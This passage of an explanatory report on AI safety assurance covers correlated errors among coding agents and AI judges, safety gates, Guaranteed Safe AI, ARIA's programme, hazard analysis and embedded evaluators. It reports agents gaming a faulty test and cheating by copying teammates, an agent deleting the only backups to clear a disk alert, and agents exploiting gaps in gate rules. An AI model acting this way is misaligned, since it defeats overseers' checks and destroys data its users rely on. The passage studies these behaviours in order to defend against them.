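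*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agent software, model and programming language varied, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

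Voting still reduced failures considerably. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that voted failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if their failures had been independent. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but a safety case cannot treat their failures as independent.

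### Language models as reviewers

Language models also share errors when they judge other models' work, which is their role in a gate like He and Yu's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

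Some of this overlap could come from questions that are hard for everyone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) raises this possibility for its own panel, in which all 32 judges were wrong on 38 questions in one test. Kohli allowed for difficulty by measuring how much 100 people disagreed about each question, and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

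Choosing different or better models does not reliably solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors persisted across model families and prompting styles. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

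A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a gate that lets any reviewer veto an action could catch errors that a majority would miss, though it would also refuse more safe actions.

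If two gates each fail with probability p and their errors have a correlation of φ, they both fail with probability p² + φp(1 − p). For p = 0.01 and φ = 0.39, that is about 0.004, or forty times the figure in a safety case that assumes the gates are independent. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's judges were wrong on about 30% of the questions and the correlation may be quite different for rare, dangerous errors.

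Measuring the correlation for rare errors is difficult. Comparing the reviewers' answers is not enough because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that share a consistent error do not contradict each other. Testers need many cases with known answers. If two gates each miss one unsafe action in 10,000, showing that both miss the same action no more than once in 10^8 takes about 3 × 10^8 unsafe test cases. For conventional programs, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* likewise concludes that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at very high reliability.

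### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code specifically to pass that test.

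In the main experiments, which used a single OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where no label marked the cheats as accepted. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

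One experiment added an AI reviewer. Although the reviewer was the same model as the workers, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw a cheat then cheated too.

This matters for any gate that tests proposals one at a time. If the reviewer always misses 1 cheat in 172 and 7% of agents cheat, about four cheats get through in 10,000 submissions. If 34% cheat, as in the reviewer experiment, about 20 get through. The gate still catches the same share of cheats but has to act about five times as often, like a safety trip behind a controller that has become less stable. With a setwise sound gate, more cheating would mean more refusals, but the bound on accidents would stay the same because it already allows for controllers that work together.

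Vaid studied only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates in real deployments could be very different. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents cut the share of cheaters in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record seems an obvious next step, but Vaid leaves it for future research.

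### What simple gates can and cannot judge

Engineers can avoid many of these problems by using a simple deterministic rule as the gate. A rule that limits a feed rate shares no training data with the agent, and a teammate's example cannot influence it. It also returns the same result every time it checks the same proposal. The rule and the agent can still rely on the same faulty sensor, but engineers already know how to look for that kind of common-cause failure.

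A deterministic rule blocks only the actions its specification covers. Some of the rules o1 generated for AgentSpec, for example, missed files similar to the ones they protected, so an agent that found a missed file could change it every time. In the theorem's terms, the allowed set contains a nonviable action, and the gate therefore offers no protection against a controller that looks for it.

The automatic check in Vaid's experiments was also a deterministic gate. It accepted any program that passed the visible tests, and it shared no training data with the agents. Because one expected answer was wrong, it accepted the cheats and rejected every correct program. The AI reviewer, which could read the code and recognise what it did, stopped 171 of the 172 cheats that the automatic check would have accepted.

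Designers can combine a deterministic rule with an AI reviewer. The rule first restricts the agent to a certified set of actions, and the reviewer may then veto actions within that set but never add to it. If the reviewer makes a mistake or the agent misleads it, the agent still cannot go beyond the set. The safety case should not count the reviewer as reducing risk until someone has measured how often it fails on the same cases as the rule.

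This arrangement works less well when safety depends on meaning, as it does with the "active" folder. A rule that forbids all deletions is easy to certify but makes the agent much less useful. If the company instead allows deletions unless the reviewer objects, the reviewer is the only protection for those files, and the company's risk depends on the reviewer's error rate, including the effect of retries.

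## Proposals to certify general-purpose AI by safety-engineering methods

The owner of a pressure vessel can show an assessor a list of hazards and a target failure rate for each safety function. Developers of general-purpose AI rarely have either, because they don't know where customers will use their systems. Researchers and companies have proposed alternatives ranging from mathematical proof to outside evaluators who work in the developer's offices.

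### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want powerful AI systems to carry a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee depends on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
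- a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification using the world model and produces evidence that others can audit

For the chemical vessel, the world model would be equations for pressure and temperature, the specification would limit the pressure, and the verifier would check each feed command. A Simplex monitor already does this for a machine with known equations. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the method to AI systems whose surroundings include people, companies and computer networks. They also want a run-time monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trusted backup that can take over.

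They argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Their model for progress is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The proposal grades each component on its own scale.

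| Component | A low level | A high level |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 4: a model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 2: written rules that a black-box AI interprets | 6: handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |

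Only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier scale count as strong guarantees. AgentSpec's handwritten rules for agents would reach level 3 on the specification scale but level 0 on the world model scale, because AgentSpec does not predict what an action will do.

If the method worked, a regulator could examine the assumptions and the proof without understanding the AI. Developers could also reuse most of the work for the next model, whereas they have to repeat most tests for each new one.

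### Can anyone model the world well enough?

One objection is that the world is too complex for an adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan of n steps is safe, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For a plan of 1,000 steps, a model that is wrong once in 1,000 steps supports a guarantee of only 37%. A guarantee of 99% needs a model that is wrong about once in 100,000 steps. By the 3/p rule, testing for this would require about 300,000 correct predictions in a row, on cases from the same distribution as later use. Engineers might manage that for a model of a pump, but it is hard to see how they could for a model of how a company's staff respond to an agent's emails.

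For human behaviour, the proposal instead lets the world model list the things a person might do, and requires the verifier to show that the plan is safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict people accurately, but may make the system too cautious to use. If the list includes a recipient misreading an email and wiring money to the wrong account, the verifier may reject every email about payments.

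Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated harmful plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so an accurate model must be possible. This is less convincing than their first reply because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome in advance. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

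Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because an assessor can challenge a written assumption. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and people may trust a poor model because it gives a precise number. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about proofs of conventional software.

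### Can anyone specify harm?

A second objection is that nobody can write a formal definition of harm. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on that person's health, finances and family, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can choose a measurable substitute, but a capable AI may find harmful actions that satisfy it. The agent with the full disk did this on a small scale when it cleared the alert by deleting the only restore copies.

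Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the problem is serious, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help people write and criticise specifications. They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define every correct output of a car's pedestrian detector, but "the car does not hit anyone" is comparatively easy to formalise.

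The eight example applications vary in how hard they are to specify. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which restates the goal instead of specifying it. The method therefore looks most promising for systems with a narrow specification, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and less so for a general-purpose agent, which has no such specification until someone limits its task.

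Proof also took too much expert time in 2024, when few people could verify software and even simple programs took them a long time. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of this work. This has been the most accurate of their predictions, and it soon changed the research programme built on their ideas.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among its test areas.

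ARIA has since changed most of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that he would have selected no team. The money went to software tools for modelling and proof.

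In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its tests on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. But ARIA wrote that fast progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper can't protect against a model that people can use without it, so the no-bypass condition would have to hold across the whole industry.

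Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann set out the programme's revised plan and described timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents write software and control systems with proofs that others can check.

Cybersecurity suits this aim because useful specifications are available. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, provided good evidence that such software can work. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. But the effort needed for proofs has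 historically risen steeply with the size of the system. Ammann is betting that AI will remove that obstacle.

The results on physical systems are more modest. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising applications. The team is working with industrial partners, but ARIA does not report any supply chain running under a proven guarantee. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active and completed theory projects, including work on certifying AI agents, as well as an open call for cybersecurity proposals.

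ARIA attributes its changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure of the mathematics. Even so, the programme has moved towards problems with clear specifications and away from the question of whether anyone can prove a general-purpose agent safe. Its tools could still help verify the firewall or access control around an agent, which would make it harder for the agent to bypass its gate. The new plan also includes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together as one system.

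### Operating domains and integrity levels

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, takes almost the opposite approach. Khlaaf wants assessors to examine one use at a time instead of seeking a guarantee for general AI. The paper appeared on a preprint server in June 2026 but dates from March 2023, so it discusses models such as GPT-3 and not the agents that followed.

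Khlaaf starts from the operational design domain, a concept from automated driving that describes the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as a motorway in clear weather. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular aircraft design for particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. She argues that assessing a general-purpose model without a domain is intractable because every application brings different risks.

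She describes a domain with five categories: the application, the people involved, how harm could occur, legally protected characteristics, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations and record the hazards they find. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin may miss cancers in some patients. In another, a numerical error in a self-driving car's software reaches the speed limit setting and causes uncontrolled acceleration.

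The assessors then rate each hazard by severity and frequency. Khlaaf's template lists the skin cancer hazard as 2B, meaning "critical" and "probable". If a hazard's rating is too high, the assessors add safety requirements and assess the hazard again.

She also separates safety from alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals people intend. An AI perfectly aligned with its user's wishes could still need requirements that protect everyone else. For example, a car that moves into the correct lane for a turn does what its designers intended, but it may cut off another driver. Her example of a safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would force a driver travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

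Khlaaf is sceptical of applying safety integrity levels to the model itself. A model's failures are systematic, so methods that count random failures do not suit it. Rigorous development also helps less than it does for ordinary software, because developers design how a network learns but not what it learns. There are also no working equivalents for these models of the usual ways to build confidence, such as static analysis and formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid part of this problem by checking the AI's outputs instead of its design, but the problem recurs if the world model they check against is itself a trained network.

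AI companies have nevertheless borrowed the idea of levels. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, as a kind of SIL framework. The resemblance is fairly superficial, because a SIL limits how often a protective function may fail, whereas an AI Safety Level describes how dangerous a model could be. Level 3, for example, covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous abilities. A developer can use such a level to decide when to add safeguards, but it doesn't specify how reliable they must be.

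Khlaaf's own method has a similar gap. Her ratings require an estimate of how often each hazard will occur, but she leaves how to make that estimate to future research. The method can therefore identify missing requirements but can't show that a system meets a numerical target. Applying it to a widely used model would also take a lot of work. Her list contains 17 application areas and eight kinds of people, which make 136 pairs before an assessor considers the other three categories.

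The burden is much smaller for a company that uses an agent for one job, and Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that harm is easier to define for a specific use. But defining the agent's domain in writing does not keep the agent inside it. A self-driving car can check whether it is on a motorway, while an office agent may have no reliable way to tell that a request to tidy some files now involves a decision about the company's backups.

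### A hazard analysis of the disk agent

Khlaaf recommends adding other methods, including system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson helped develop. Engineers use STPA to find accidents that could arise from interactions between parts, even when every part works as designed. The full-disk example shows how its steps would apply to an AI agent.

The analysts first identify the loss the company wants to avoid, which is being unable to restore its database. The hazard is a state in which no usable backup exists. The analysts then draw the control structure, in which the company gives the agent a goal, the agent sends commands to the storage system, and the storage system returns folder names and the amount of free space.

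The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA uses four standard prompts for this.

| Prompt | Example for the disk agent |
|---|---|
| Giving the command causes a hazard | It deletes the only restore copies |
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | It frees no space, so the database can't write new backups |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It deletes the original before the copy is complete |
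| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It stops a move halfway, leaving each volume with part of a backup |

Finally, they look for reasons the agent might do each of these things. In the first case, the agent misreads the folder name "active", and nothing in the feedback corrects the mistake. The agent, the storage system and the disk gauge have all worked as designed. The analysis therefore leads to a new requirement that either the storage system report which files are restore copies or the company keep those copies where the agent can't reach them.

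This is more useful than asking how often the language model makes mistakes, because either change protects the backups even after the company replaces the model. The method still depends on which losses the analysts think to list. If they omit the loss of the restore copies, the four prompts won't reveal it. The method also produces requirements but no failure rate, so someone has to test whether the finished system meets them.

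### Evaluators inside AI companies

A hazard analysis or proof is more credible if an independent assessor checks it, as IEC 61508 requires for safety functions. AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily, on terms the companies negotiate.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their publications, but it can require them to remove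 some sensitive information.

OpenAI announced similar agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Assessor | Who can refuse release |
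|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Independent person, department or organisation, depending on the SIL | A customer or regulator that requires compliance |
| EU Machinery Regulation, for learned safety components | Notified body | The notified body, by withholding its approval |
| Anthropic | Six METR staff | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Four organisations | OpenAI |

The evaluators can therefore criticise a release but can't stop it. Their influence depends on whether customers, governments or the company's own managers act on what they publish.

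METR's first reports under the new arrangement show that it can disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its models might speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

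The larger investigation behind this review took eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, about half a year of one person's work, and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. In this respect, METR is more independent than a typical notified body, which charges the manufacturers it assesses.

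Outsiders can check much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe which important evidence was missing. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers advance faster.

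That reason is understandable, and manufacturers also keep much of their safety evidence confidential. But an IEC 61508 assessor compares the evidence with a written requirement, so an outsider at least knows what the product had to achieve. METR had to interpret evidence that its own researchers and Anthropic's found ambiguous. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers who can't see the evidence therefore have to rely heavily on METR's expertise.

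When Anthropic announced the arrangement, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her company was in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work, so she had a stake in the question. Still, repeatable tests would let another organisation check METR's findings. That would be especially valuable because METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a mistake in its methods could affect its conclusions about both.

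A notified body refuses a certificate when a product fails requirements set by lawmakers. To have the power to block a release, AI evaluators would need comparable requirements as well as new contract terms. They would also need a rule for cases like the July models, where the evidence made it plausible but not certain that a model had crossed a threshold. A rule that counted uncertainty against the developer could let evaluators delay many harmless models, while the opposite rule could let a company benefit from leaving the evidence unclear.
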